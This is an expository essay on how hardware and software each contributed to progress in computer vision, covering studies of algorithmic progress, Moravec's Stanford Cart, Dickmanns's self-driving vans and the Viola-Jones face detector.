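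Grace mostly took the total progress in a field, estimated how much faster machines should have contributed, and credited the rest to software. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and hardware seems to account for roughly half of that, though the estimates are very noisy. The largest number factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades, while the computing power used for the records grew 10,000-fold. Grace could not tell how much of the increase in computing power came from better hardware and how much from using more hardware. The summary for machine learning, which includes vision, describes trends in accuracy but doesn't separate the contributions of hardware and software.

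Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, give computing power a larger role. In chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, they found that computing power statistically explained between 49% and 94% of the improvement, and that steady gains in performance required exponential growth in computing power. But algorithms improved over the same years as computers, so a statistical fit can attribute gains from one to the other, much as in Whitfill's simulations. Computing power also grows when a weather agency buys a bigger supercomputer, even if chips have not improved. The 49% to 94% range is therefore best read as an upper estimate of the share due to better hardware.

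All these fields have good records of progress, which may make them unusual. Sherry and Thompson, in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, tried to avoid this problem by starting from textbooks. They used 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers to reconstruct the history of 128 families of algorithms, where a family is the set of known methods for one problem, such as sorting. They then calculated how the number of steps needed in the worst case had fallen over the decades as new methods appeared. They measured hardware progress with a standard processor benchmark, on which speed rose about 50,000-fold between 1978 and 2017, or about 32% a year.

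| Size of the input | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand items | 17% | 6% |
| 1 million items | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion items | 45% | 28% |

Nearly half of the families improved little or not at all, even for large inputs. Some already had the best possible method, and others may have attracted little research. Another 13% improved by more than 1,000% a year. Most of these moved from an exponential number of steps, which multiplies each time the input grows by one item, to a number that grows far more slowly. No plausible improvement in chips could have matched that change. On a machine doing a billion steps a second, a method that needs 2 to the power *n* steps would take about 40 trillion years to process 100 items, while a method that needs *n*² steps would take 10,000 steps, or 10 microseconds.

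The published version of the study covers 113 families and has similar results. *How quickly do algorithms improve?*, an MIT article (Gordon, 2021), reports that 43% of the families matched or beat Moore's law on large problems, and 14% were far ahead of it.

Grace found that progress was mostly smooth from year to year, while Sherry and Thompson found large, infrequent jumps, with a typical algorithm family improving only once or twice after its first method appeared. Both findings can be right because a benchmark such as Bixby's averages over many problems, as Hernandez and Brown note, and the average hides the jumps in each one.

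Sherry and Thompson included only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer, so their study doesn't cover neural networks or the approximate methods that many engineers use. The standard notation for step counts also ignores constant factors. They reconstructed fuller counts for 62% of the algorithm families and found that the constants made almost no difference overall. There are exceptions, such as the theoretically fastest methods of multiplying large matrices, whose constants are so large that nobody uses them.

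### Faster code for the same method

Worst-case step counts also leave out how well a program uses the chip. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, measured this with the same matrix multiplication as Chen's lecture and got a similar total speedup of about 63,000-fold on one machine. Moving from Python to C made the program 47 times faster, and fitting the C program to the chip made it a further 1,300 times faster.

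Companies such as Gurobi sell code that engineers have already tuned heavily, so tuning accounts for much less of the gains that Koch and colleagues measured.

### What to expect of computer vision

The table compares the main results. The comparison is approximate because the shares for optimisation solvers use the logarithmic scale, while the others come from problems solved, rating points or the study's own statement.

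| Study | Field | Software's share of the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Bixby's tests, Moore's law for hardware | Mixed-integer solvers | 65% |
| Lodi's test, Moore's law for hardware | Mixed-integer solvers | 43% |
| Koch and colleagues | Linear solvers | 42% |
| Koch and colleagues | Mixed-integer solvers | 57% |
| Fichte and colleagues | SAT solvers | 50–55% |
| Adamczewski | Chess | 33% |
| VandeWettering | Chess | 31% |
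| *benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* | Chess, eight years | 50–70% |
| Grace | Several fields | 33–50% |

Software's share lies between about 30% and 70% in every row. If vision is like these fields, neither hardware nor software supplied nearly all of the gain, and a claim of 90% for either needs unusually good evidence. The typical history that Koch and colleagues describe also suggests that software did more to make vision tasks possible, and hardware did more to lower their cost once they were easy.

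Their 20-fold hardware gain suggests that transistor counts are a poor way to estimate how much a newer chip sped up an old vision program. A vision program from 2001 would also have needed rewriting before it could use a newer processor's extra cores or new instructions.

The figures may not carry over to computer vision, for several reasons. One is that they come disproportionately from fields where progress was fast. Grace warns that easily measured qualities may improve faster than those users care about, and that people notice and report the algorithms that improve quickly. In SAT-solving contests, for example, where the organisers choose the problems in advance, Grace found gains of 5 to 15% a year, but surveys that chose their problems afterwards showed much faster progress. Investment matters too. Airlines and manufacturers will pay for better optimisation solvers, and *An overview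 of mathematical programming solvers* lists new ones since 2019 from Alibaba, Huawei and Lenovo, among others. Image recognition has also had heavy investment and a popular benchmark, so its measured progress may be typical of these favoured fields. A less popular task, such as spotting a plant disease, could have improved more slowly, unless its developers could borrow methods from image recognition.

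The size of the task matters too. Solver researchers allow a program minutes or hours for one problem, and software gains were largest on the problems that took longest. Between the 1997 and 2002 versions of CPLEX, the average speed-up was 12-fold, but it was 528-fold for problems that had taken the older version more than 27 hours. Real-time vision repeats a small job every 33 milliseconds. A 640 by 480 image has about 307,000 pixels, and for inputs of up to a million items, the median algorithm family in Sherry and Thompson's study improved at less than half the rate of hardware. On that evidence alone, hardware would deserve more of the credit for vision than it gets for solvers.

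A face detector can miss an occasional face and still be useful, so vision researchers can save computation by accepting slightly worse answers. The solvers in the linear programming studies could not do this because they had to find the best plan. Image recognition also improves when developers train a system on more labelled pictures, so part of its progress may be due to neither hardware nor software.

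## How far did faster processors carry computer vision before 2000?

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the strongest historical case for hardware, arguing that robots began to see usefully when their computers became fast enough, and that clever programs alone could not have made this possible. His argument grew out of a robot he programmed at Stanford University in the 1970s, which needed about ten minutes of computing to move one metre.

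### The Stanford Cart

The Stanford Cart was a trolley with a television camera and a radio link to a PDP-10, a mainframe computer that ran about a million instructions a second (1 MIPS). *The Stanford Cart and The CMU Rover* (Moravec, 1983) describes how its program found a way round obstacles using only the camera. At each stop, the camera slid along a 52-centimetre track and took nine pictures. The program picked out about 30 distinctive patches, such as corners, in the middle picture and searched for each of them in the other eight. Near objects shift more than distant ones when a camera moves sideways, so the program could work out each patch's distance from its shift. Each of the 36 possible pairs of pictures gave a separate estimate, and the program dropped patches whose estimates disagreed. It then planned a path, drove the Cart about a metre and started again.

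The Cart finished several 20-metre courses in about five hours each. It lost track of its position about every 20 metres, according to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's page *Slow, risky 3D navigation (1 MIPS)*.

Ten minutes at 1 MIPS is 600 million instructions. The same program would have needed about 600 MIPS to move at a metre a second, a slow walking pace. By Moravec's figures, the computers available to individual robotics programs did not reach 500 MIPS until 1998.

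Even so, the Cart depended heavily on efficient software. To find a patch of 6 by 6 pixels in another picture, the program first compared it with a shrunken copy of that picture, about 15 by 16 pixels. It then searched only the small area indicated by the best match in the next, sharper copy, and so on up to the full picture. By the sizes that Moravec gives, this takes about 300 comparisons per patch, nearly 200 times fewer than the 59,000 or so needed to try every position in the full picture. It was also more reliable.

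Another improvement came from a motor that slid the camera from side to side. An earlier version of the program tracked patches as the Cart rolled forward, and it worked out the wrong movement 10 to 20% of the time. In *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World by a Seeing Robot Rover*, Moravec (1980) writes that the extra views from the sliding camera "broke the back of the problem". He recalls building it in imitation of pet lizards he had watched sway their heads from side to side before pouncing on flies.

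### A ladder of vision tasks

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, arranged thirty years of vision research by the processor speed each task seemed to need:

| Processor speed | Task | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line, or a white spot on a mottled background | Early line-following programs |
| 10 MIPS | Follow complex grey patches | Smart bombs, cruise missiles, early self-driving vans |
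| 100 MIPS | Follow moderately unpredictable features, such as roads | Long trips by Navlab, Carnegie Mellon University's self-driving vehicles |
| 1,000 MIPS | Build a rough three-dimensional picture of the surroundings | Several programs that compare views from two or more cameras |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter | Programs that took about an hour at 10 MIPS |

Faces are not on the ladder, though an ordinary PC could find them in live video by 2001.

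The top step is an extrapolation, and even that machine would be too slow to keep up with a camera. An hour at 10 MIPS is 36 billion instructions, which a 10,000-MIPS machine would run in 3.6 seconds. That might suit a robot arm picking parts out of a bin, but doing the same work on each of 30 frames a second would take about a million MIPS.

Moravec checked the upper part of the ladder against the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million places in the image, roughly ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for one such detection, so

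100 instructions × 1 million detections × 10 times a second = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The same figures help explain the bottom step. A 1-MIPS computer handling ten frames a second can run 100,000 instructions per frame, enough for 1,000 detections. That would cover a window about 32 pixels square, a sensible area to watch when following a line.

But the figure of 100 instructions depends on the program, and a better method could need fewer. The figure was also uncertain at the time. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) puts it at "a few hundred", which would raise the total to several thousand MIPS. The estimate is therefore best read as the computing power needed to do the retina's job with 1990s software, and it doesn't rule out a program that needs less.

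### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Computers improved enormously between 1960 and 1990, so it needs explaining why robots were still so slow at the end of that time. Moravec's answer is that the computers behind individual AI programs hardly got faster at all. They got cheaper:

| Period | Typical research computer | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-6 and similar machines | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
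| 1970s | PDP-10 | About $1 million | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | About 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

Early AI programs ran on some of the largest computers of their day. Funding shrank after the first disappointments, and laboratories kept old machines through the 1970s. When funding returned, there were more research groups, and they used falling prices to buy more computers. Departments went from sharing one machine to having one for each project and then one for each researcher. By 1990 every researcher had a computer and there was little reason to buy anything slower than 1 MIPS, so further hardware improvements went into speed. The power available to each program then roughly doubled every year, to 30 MIPS in 1994 and 500 in 1998.

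Weapons laboratories kept buying new, faster supercomputers in those decades, but roboticists did not use them because of the cost. Moravec (2003) explains in *Robots, After All* that a robot's computer could at best replace a human driver, whose work was worth perhaps $10 an hour, while supercomputer time cost at least $500 an hour.

Research on robot vision changed quickly once computers got faster. In the mid-1990s, as microprocessors reached 100 MIPS, experimental robots began to map office corridors and plan routes through them, and vehicles steered themselves across countries.

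This timing is better evidence that hardware mattered than the ladder is. For three decades researchers could try any idea on machines of about the same speed, and by Moravec's account robots did not improve substantially. If missing ideas had been the main obstacle, it would be a strange coincidence that they arrived just as computers sped up.

Some of the slow progress in those years was also due to bad radios. Moravec spent nine months repairing and then rebuilding the transmitter that sent the Cart's pictures to the computer. A new one cost $4,000, about ten times more than the laboratory had ever spent on the Cart's hardware, and he had to show that he could do computer vision before he could buy one.

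During the plateau, the price of 1 MIPS fell about a thousandfold between the 1970s and 1990. The lower price did almost nothing to make vision real-time, but it made vision much cheaper once programs could run in real time.

### Were ideas missing instead?

Moravec's view was unpopular when he formed it. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that John McCarthy, his adviser and one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were powerful enough for human-level intelligence. McCarthy believed the field lacked theory, and joked that it needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

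Decades later, McCarthy (2007) still held this opinion, writing in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* that the computers of 30 years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He thought that if a program needs a lot of computation to match people, its designers don't understand how to do the task efficiently. His main example was chess, where programs examined far more positions than a human player does.

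McCarthy was writing about intelligence in general, and his position is harder to defend for vision. A picture from the Cart had about 61,000 pixels. At ten frames a second, a 1-MIPS computer has fewer than two instructions for each pixel. Even fetching a pixel and comparing it with its neighbour takes more than that, so no program could have examined every pixel in real time. McCarthy's position holds only if a vision program can ignore most of what the camera sees.

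Moravec's ladder shows only a correlation, because it compares old programs on old machines with new programs on new machines. It doesn't test old programs on new machines or new programs on old ones. Moravec himself describes how the programs changed. At 1 MIPS, the best results came from code that experts had carefully written by hand. At 100 MIPS, programs weighed each picture against many possible interpretations and had so many adjustable settings that learning from examples set them better than programmers could.

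Programs for reading printed text followed this pattern. Good ones appeared in the late 1980s, when common computers reached 10 MIPS. They used hand-built detectors for parts of letters and very little learning. Programs that could be trained on unusual typefaces came after computers passed 100 MIPS. Faster processors made learning practical, but people still had to invent the learning methods, which a ranking by MIPS leaves out.

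Moravec's later work allows a rough split between the contributions of hardware and software. In the 1980s his laboratory developed a way to combine noisy measurements into a map by dividing space into cells and adding up the evidence that each cell was empty or occupied. This worked well for flat maps, but three-dimensional maps, with about a thousand times more detail, seemed to need far too much computing. Moravec reports that in 1992 he found "economies of scale and other tricks" that cut the computing needed by a factor of a hundred. The resulting program handled more than one set of camera views a second on a 1,000-MIPS computer, enough for a robot moving at a slow walk.

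Without the hundredfold software savings of 1992, the same speed would have taken up to 100,000 MIPS. From 1990 to 2000, the computers available to research robots went from 1 MIPS to 1,000. Hardware therefore supplied three of the five tenfold improvements, or 60%, and software the other two. Software's 40% is probably a little high for this decade of this task, because the hundredfold figure is Moravec's own and may not apply to every part of the program. Software's share is still large by his figures, although he is hardware's leading advocate.

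### A van that ignored most of the picture

Ernst Dickmanns, an engineer at the university of the German armed forces in Munich, showed how much a program could ignore and still steer a vehicle. In 1987 his group's five-ton van, VaMoRs, steered itself along a stretch of motorway not yet open to the public at 96 kilometres an hour, the most its engine allowed. According to Dickmanns (2015), in *Contributions to Visual Autonomous Driving*, the vision system ran on about a dozen 16-bit Intel microprocessors, while most other groups needed many seconds or even minutes for each image.

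The program used mathematical models of the road and of the van's motion to predict where the edges of the lane would appear in the next frame. German motorways follow strict design rules, with curves that tighten and straighten gradually, so two numbers were enough to describe the bend of a flat road nearby. The processors read only windows of 32 by 32 pixels around the predicted positions. If an edge appeared somewhere else, the program used the difference to correct the models. It never had to store whole images or compare one with the next.

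An earlier version of the system could read at most six windows, together about a tenth of a 240 by 240 pixel picture. According to the group's account of a *Skidpan demo to Daimler-Benz AG in 1986*, the van's system took its windows from images of 320 by 120 pixels, 12.5 times a second, so it had 80 milliseconds for each image.

Dickmanns insisted on processing at least ten images a second, partly because the program's job is easier when less changes between images. At that rate, a van travelling at 36 kilometres an hour moves only one metre between images, and the lane edges hardly shift. If the program took ten seconds per image, the van would move 100 metres in that time, and nothing would be where the program predicted. Faster chips therefore reduced the work needed for each image as well as doing it faster, a gain that depended on both hardware and software.

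In *Vehicles Capable of Dynamic Vision*, Dickmanns estimates that feeding predictions back into the image processing made it 10 to 100 times more efficient. The survey covers two decades in which computing power grew 10,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, software would account for 20 to 33% of the combined gain. This figure is very rough because Dickmanns was estimating the benefit of his own method, and the task also became much harder over those years.

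Dickmanns's 1987 drive doesn't fit Moravec's timing very well, because it happened three years before the computers in AI laboratories began to speed up. It fits better with the ladder, which lists early self-driving vans at 10 MIPS. Dickmanns avoided the plateau by linking a dozen cheap chips when most researchers had one general-purpose machine each.

Dickmanns counted on faster hardware from the start. When he chose the field in the 1970s, he expected microprocessors to become ten times faster every four to five years, and a million times faster within two or three decades. His retrospective, *Evolution of the "4-D Approach" to Dynamic Vision for Vehicles* (Dickmanns, 2024), reports that roughly this growth rate has held since the 1970s.

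Prediction worked so well in 1987 partly because an empty motorway is one of the simplest driving scenes. In 1994 two Mercedes saloons with the group's newer system drove in ordinary three-lane traffic near Paris at up to 130 kilometres an hour. One of them, VaMP, could track up to ten other vehicles. In 1995 VaMP drove about 1,600 kilometres between Munich and Odense in Denmark, about 95% of it without help.

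Limited computing power had a lot to do with the failures on that trip. At German roadworks, temporary yellow lines override the white ones, but the system worked in black and white and could not tell the two apart. Processing colour needed much more computing power. The second part of Dickmanns's *Contributions to Visual Autonomous Driving* also mentions student programs for recognising moving people, which existed by the mid-1990s but could not run in real time.

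### Special hardware before fast chips were cheap

Researchers who needed more speed than ordinary processors offered could build or buy specialised ones. Moravec estimates that a general-purpose computer may use ten or more times the resources of a machine specialised for one task. But a specialised machine has to be replaced when the task changes, as it usually does in research.

Carnegie Mellon's first Navlab was a converted van that carried racks of computers, laser scanners and colour cameras. For vision, its developers used the Warp, a chain of linked processors that could perform 100 million floating-point operations a second. *Implementation and Performance of a Complex Vision System on a Systolic Array Machine* (Clune, Crisman and colleagues, 1987) describes running a navigation program called FIDO on the Warp. FIDO compared camera views to find obstacles, much as the Cart had. FIDO's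 ancestor took 15 minutes for each step, while the Warp version took less than five seconds, making it at least 180 times faster. FIDO's robot could now move without stopping, at 10 centimetres a second.

In the same year, VaMoRs, running on a dozen ordinary chips, drove more than 250 times faster than FIDO. FIDO looked for obstacles that could be anywhere, while VaMoRs followed a road whose shape was largely known in advance. Choosing an easier task and using everything known about it could increase a vehicle's speed more than a supercomputer could.

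Crisman and Webb (1991), in *The Warp machine on Navlab*, report that the Warp machine ran two programs that followed roads by their colour. One used a neural network that learned the road's appearance as it drove. They also discuss the limitations of attaching a special processor to an ordinary computer.

Later vehicles relied less on specialized hardware. *PANS* (Jochem, Pomerleau and colleagues, 1995) describes a portable system that could steer any passenger car, built because earlier equipment had been too expensive or inconvenient for long tests. The system logged more than 6,000 miles in six months. Navlab 5 crossed the United States that year, though Dickmanns calls the drive only partially autonomous.

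Signal-processing chips, which are built for repetitive arithmetic on sound or images, were a cheaper way to add computing power. Moravec gives an example from speech recognition. In 1992, Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx II program ran on a 15-MIPS workstation and got most of its computing power from an additional 100 MIPS of signal-processing circuits.

Some researchers designed camera sensors that detected edges or movement on the chip itself and passed on only the results. An inexpensive microcontroller could then do the rest, because it no longer had to read every pixel. By 1999 a pair of these sensors and one microcontroller could solve a simplified navigation problem. Like Dickmanns's windows, the sensors saved computation by discarding data early, but changing what they detected meant making a new chip.

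The saloons near Paris used transputers, European microprocessors linked directly to their neighbours so that they could pass whole small images to each other. VaMP, one of the cars, had about 60 transputers, 46 of them for image processing, and its vision system cost more than the car itself.

When the promised second generation of transputers failed to appear, the group replaced most of its transputers with PowerPC chips that had ten times the computing power. The system could then process twice as many images a second with a fifth as many processors. That is a tenfold gain per processor, so the new chips explain practically all of the improvement. According to Dickmanns, ordinary PCs were good enough a few years later for the group to build a real-time vision system from standard machines, and it only had to write new software.

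## Why could an ordinary PC find faces in live video by 2001?

Dickmanns's program could predict where lane edges would appear, but a face can appear anywhere in a picture and at any size. The usual way to find one is to test whether a small square window of the picture contains a face, and to repeat this for every position and many sizes. The detector in *Neural Network-Based Face Detection* (Rowley, Baluja and Kanade, 1998) had to check 246,766 windows in a picture of only 320 by 240 pixels. Nearly all such windows contain no face.

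In *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (2001), Paul Viola and Michael Jones presented a face detector that searched images of 384 by 288 pixels at 15 frames a second on a PC with a 700 MHz Pentium III processor. Other fast systems had narrowed the search by looking for movement or skin colour, but this one used only the brightness of the pixels in a single frame. OpenCV, a free library of vision code, later distributed the detector.

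### Adding up rectangles

The detector's basic test, or feature, compares the total brightness of neighbouring rectangles inside the window. One useful feature checks whether the band across the eyes is darker than the band across the upper cheeks, and another checks whether the eyes are darker than the bridge of the nose. Each feature has two, three or four rectangles, and more than 180,000 different features fit in a window of 24 by 24 pixels.

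Adding up the pixels of every rectangle would be slow. The program avoids this with an integral image, a table in which each entry is the sum of all the pixels above and to the left of a position, including the pixel at that position. It can fill in the table in one pass over the picture, with a few operations per pixel. Here is an example with nine invented pixels:

| Row | Brightness of the pixels | Integral image |
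|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1, 3 | 2, 3, 6 |
| Middle | 4, 0, 5 | 6, 7, 15 |
| Bottom | 1, 6, 2 | 7, 14, 24 |

The four pixels at the bottom right (0, 5, 6 and 2) add up to 13. To get this from the integral image, the program takes the total for the whole picture, 24, and subtracts the top row, 6, and the left column, 7. Both of those include the top-left pixel, so it adds that 2 back:

24 − 6 − 7 + 2 = 13.

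Summing the pixels in any rectangle takes four look-ups like these. A rectangle of 100 by 100 pixels therefore needs four look-ups instead of 10,000, though there is no saving for a rectangle of only four pixels. Neighbouring rectangles share corners, so a two-rectangle feature needs only six look-ups.

Large rectangles take no longer to process than small ones, so the program can look for bigger faces by enlarging the features. Most other detectors kept the window the same size and made a series of shrunken copies of the picture. In *Robust Real-Time Face Detection*, Viola and Jones (2004) report that making 12 such copies takes about 0.05 seconds on the same Pentium III, three quarters of the time their detector needs for the whole job. They note that special hardware, or instructions such as Intel's MMX, could change the comparison.

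### Choosing a few features out of 180,000

Even with quick sums, computing every feature in every window would take far too long. AdaBoost, a learning algorithm that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1995, selects a small set of features that work well together. It combines many weak rules into an accurate one. Here each weak rule is a single feature with a threshold, such as "the eyes are darker than the cheeks by at least this amount". The training examples are windows that people have labelled as faces or non-faces, and each example has a weight.

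1. The algorithm finds the feature and threshold with the lowest weighted error, ε.
2. It multiplies the weight of every example that this rule got right by ε ÷ (1 − ε), so that the mistakes count for more in the next round.
3. It rescales the weights to add up to one and returns to step 1, until it has enough features.

The chosen rules then vote. A rule with error ε has a vote of strength log((1 − ε) ÷ ε), so a rule with a 20% error has about seven times the influence of one with a 45% error. In its basic form, the classifier accepts a window as a face if the votes in favour add up to at least half of the total strength.

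A classifier with 200 features found 95% of the faces in a test and gave one false alarm per 14,084 windows. A 384 by 288 picture has roughly 70,000 windows at the settings of the speed test, so this classifier would raise about five false alarms per picture. It also took 0.7 seconds per picture, and adding features would make it more accurate but slower.

### Rejecting most windows early

The detector avoids this problem by spending very little time on most windows. It is a cascade of 38 classifiers, each trained with AdaBoost. The first has one feature, the next has ten, and later ones have more, for a total of 6,061 features. The detector discards a window as soon as it fails any classifier, and counts it as a face only if it passes all 38.

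Early classifiers must almost never reject a real face, because no later stage can recover it. Viola and Jones therefore lowered the thresholds of these classifiers until nearly every face passed, even though many other windows passed too. In one trial, a classifier with two features let through every face and 40% of the non-faces, using about 60 processor instructions per window.

The stages' pass rates multiply. If ten stages each pass 99% of faces and 30% of other windows, the cascade passes about 90% of the faces (0.99^10) and about six in a million of the other windows (0.3^10).

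On the standard test pictures, the detector computed an average of 10 of its 6,061 features per window. For a picture with 70,000 windows, that is 700,000 features instead of 424 million. Viola and Jones later reported an average of 8 for a slightly different version. They also measured the cascade's effect separately by comparing a single 200-feature classifier with a cascade of ten 20-feature classifiers. The cascade was about as accurate and nearly ten times faster.

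Training was much slower, taking weeks on a 466 MHz workstation. A 1 MIPS machine would have needed about nine years for each of those weeks. People marked 4,916 faces by hand in pictures from the web, and each stage after the first learned from false alarms that earlier stages raised on pictures without faces.

### Was it as accurate as its rivals?

Viola and Jones estimated that their detector was about 15 times faster than the Rowley-Baluja-Kanade detector, which they considered the fastest until then, and about 600 times faster than one by Henry Schneiderman and Takeo Kanade. The usual test of accuracy was a set of 130 pictures containing 507 faces. A detector can find more of them if its users tolerate more false alarms, so the table gives the share of faces found at several totals of false alarms:

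| False alarms in 130 pictures | Viola-Jones | Rowley-Baluja-Kanade | Schneiderman-Kanade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76.1% | 83.2% | – |
| 31 | 88.4% | 86.0% | – |
| 65 | 92.0% | – | 94.4% |
| 95 | 92.9% | 89.2% | – |
| 167 | 93.9% | 90.1% | – |

The Viola-Jones detector did worse than the Rowley-Baluja-Kanade detector when false alarms had to be very rare and slightly better otherwise. It was a little less accurate than the Schneiderman-Kanade detector, although that result leaves out five pictures of drawn faces.

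The speeds and these accuracies were measured at different settings. The Viola-Jones accuracies come from a fine scan of 75 million windows, while the 0.067 seconds comes from a coarser scan of a quarter as many. Viola and Jones say the coarser scan lowers the detection rate only slightly. The 15-fold comparison also uses the fastest version of the older detector. Rowley reports that this version performed about as well as a cautious setting that found 77.9% of the faces with very few false alarms, so its accuracy was below most of the figures in the table. These differences affect the comparison in opposite directions, and 15 is a reasonable estimate of the gain in speed at similar accuracy.

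The 600-fold figure is less reliable. Schneiderman and Kanade had two face detectors. One found only faces looking at the camera, scored the 94.4%, and took about five seconds on a 320 by 240 picture. The other also found faces in profile and took about a minute. A detector 600 times slower than Viola and Jones's would take about 40 seconds on their PC. This suggests that Viola and Jones timed the slower detector, which was doing a harder job.

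### Dividing the credit

A 700 MHz processor runs about 47 million clock cycles in the 0.067 seconds it takes to process a frame. If each cycle completes about one instruction, a 1-MIPS computer, which by Moravec's figures was the typical research machine until 1990, would need 47 seconds per frame. At 15 frames a second, it would have less than one instruction per pixel, too few even to build the integral image. No improvement to this algorithm would have produced live face detection on that hardware.

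By 1998 Moravec's research computers had reached 500 MIPS, enough to run the Viola-Jones detector at about ten frames a second. So for most of the three years before 2001, the main thing missing was the better algorithm. The detector also ran on computers slower than a desktop PC, reaching two frames a second on a Compaq iPaq, a handheld with a 200-MIPS processor and no floating-point hardware.

A 15-fold gain is nearly four doublings. If chips double in speed every 18 months, a popular version of Moore's law, hardware alone would have needed nearly six years to match it, and the older detector would have reached 15 frames a second on a PC in about 2007. The three years from 1998 to 2001 contain two such doublings, or a fourfold hardware gain. On a logarithmic scale, software's share is then

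log 15 ÷ log (15 × 4) = 66%.

The published timings also allow a rough estimate of the hardware gain. Rowley's fast version took 7.2 seconds for a 320 by 240 picture on a 200 MHz Silicon Graphics workstation, so it should take about 10 seconds for a 384 by 288 picture, which has 1.44 times as many pixels. If it was 15 times slower than the Viola-Jones detector on the Pentium III, it took about one second on that machine, or roughly a tenth of the time.

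| | 200 MHz workstation | 700 MHz Pentium III |
|---|---|---|
| Rowley-Baluja-Kanade, fast version | 10 seconds | 1 second |
| Viola-Jones | 0.7 seconds (estimated) | 0.067 seconds |

The estimate in the bottom-left cell assumes that the hardware and software gains multiply. Live face detection on this scale needed both the new machine and the new program, because either alone would have fallen far short of 15 frames a second. The hardware gain here is tenfold instead of fourfold, perhaps because the workstation was already several years old in 1998, so software's share falls to 54%. The copy of the program that Viola and Jones received may also have been faster than the published one, in which case software accounts for part of the tenfold gain.

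Other starting points give very different answers:

| Starting point | Hardware gain | Software gain | Software's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rowley-Baluja-Kanade fast version, 18-month doublings from 1998 | 4 | 15 | 66% |
| The same version, hardware gain from the timings | 10 | 15 | 54% |
| Rowley-Baluja-Kanade slow version, hardware gain from the timings | 10 | 800 | 74% |
| Schneiderman-Kanade, 18-month doublings from 2000 | 1.6 | 600 | 93% |
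| 18-month doublings from 1990 | 160 | 15 | 35% |
| 18-month doublings from 1980 | 16,000 | 15 | 22% |

The slow version in the third row took 383 seconds on the same workstation. Rowley cut this to 7.2 seconds by training a network that tolerates off-centre faces and can therefore move in steps of 10 pixels. The original networks then check only the places it picks out. This made the detector 53 times faster on the same hardware, but the share of faces found fell from about 86% to about 78%.

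The 93% software share in the Schneiderman-Kanade comparison depends on a doubtful 600-fold software speedup and on only one year of hardware improvement. If hardware had become four times faster, software's share would be 82%.

The bottom two rows include hardware gains since 1980 or 1990 but software gains only since 1998. This is valid only if somebody could have written a detector as efficient as the 1998 one at the earlier date. If face-detection methods had improved just tenfold between 1990 and 1998, software's share since 1990 would be half, not 35%. The hardware column also has a problem, because research computers stayed at about 1 MIPS through the 1980s. The speed available to one program therefore rose only about 700-fold from either date, which would make software's share 29%. The 16,000-fold gain is closer to the growth in computing per dollar.

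The estimates that start from the fast 1998 detector are the most informative, because they compare two programs that did the same job at similar accuracy. By these estimates, software accounts for half to two thirds of the last step to real time. They don't show how much hardware contributed to earlier detectors.

### Pedestrians before neural networks

Faces are unusually well suited to brightness tests because eyes are darker than cheeks on most people. Pedestrians wear all kinds of clothes, so the detector that Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs published in 2005 relied on edges instead. It measures how sharply and in which direction the brightness changes at each pixel, then adds up the directions within small cells of the window. The outline of a head and shoulders produces similar totals whatever the person is wearing.

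This made detection more accurate but much slower. *The Fastest Pedestrian Detector in the West* (Dollár, Belongie and Perona, 2010) reported that recent detectors took between 1 and 30 seconds to process a 640 by 480 frame on modern hardware. Nine years earlier, a PC could find faces at 15 frames a second. Researchers had used the faster chips to improve accuracy. When set to find 80% of pedestrians, the Viola-Jones method raised ten false alarms per picture, the Dalal-Triggs method one, and the best methods of 2010 about 0.1.

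The table shows the pedestrians missed in a standard set of photographs when the detector is allowed one false alarm per picture. Speeds are for frames of 640 by 480 pixels, and Dollár and colleagues adjusted the first four speeds to match a single modern computer.

| Detector | Year | Hardware | Frames a second | Pedestrians missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viola-Jones | 2001 | Computer of about 2010 | 0.45 | 47.5% |
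| Dalal-Triggs | 2005 | Same | 0.24 | 23.1% |
| Integral channel features | 2009 | Same | 1.18 | 8.7% |
| Dollár and colleagues | 2010 | Same | 6.49 | 9.3% |
| Benenson and colleagues | 2012 | Nvidia GTX 470 graphics card | 50 | 6.8% |

The Viola-Jones method is slow here because the code searched shrunken copies of the picture instead of enlarging the features, as the method allows. Scaled to this picture size, the original face detector's speed on the 2001 PC would have been about five frames a second. The pedestrian version was more than ten times slower on a much newer machine. The two programs detected different things, so the comparison is only a rough guide to how much speed an implementation can lose.

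Edge totals can't be rescaled as simply as brightness sums, because shrinking a picture removes fine detail. Detectors therefore made 8 to 16 shrunken copies for each halving in size and measured the edges in every copy, which took at least a second per frame even in highly optimised code. Dollár and colleagues found that the loss of detail is predictable. Halving the width and height cuts the edge total to about 32% on average, compared with 50% if no detail disappeared, and the figure is the same for pictures with and without pedestrians. Their program measures edges in one copy per halving and estimates the totals for the others. Using one copy per halving instead of eight reduces the combined pixel count of the copies from about 6.3 times that of the original picture to 1.33 times. The detector became 5.5 times faster, and its miss rate rose by 0.6 percentage points.

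The 2005 and 2010 detectors ran on the same computer, so the 27-fold difference in speed between them is entirely due to software. If chip speed doubled every 18 months, chips would have become about ten times faster over those five years. Software's share of the combined speedup would then be 59% on a log scale, or more if we also count the later detector's better accuracy.

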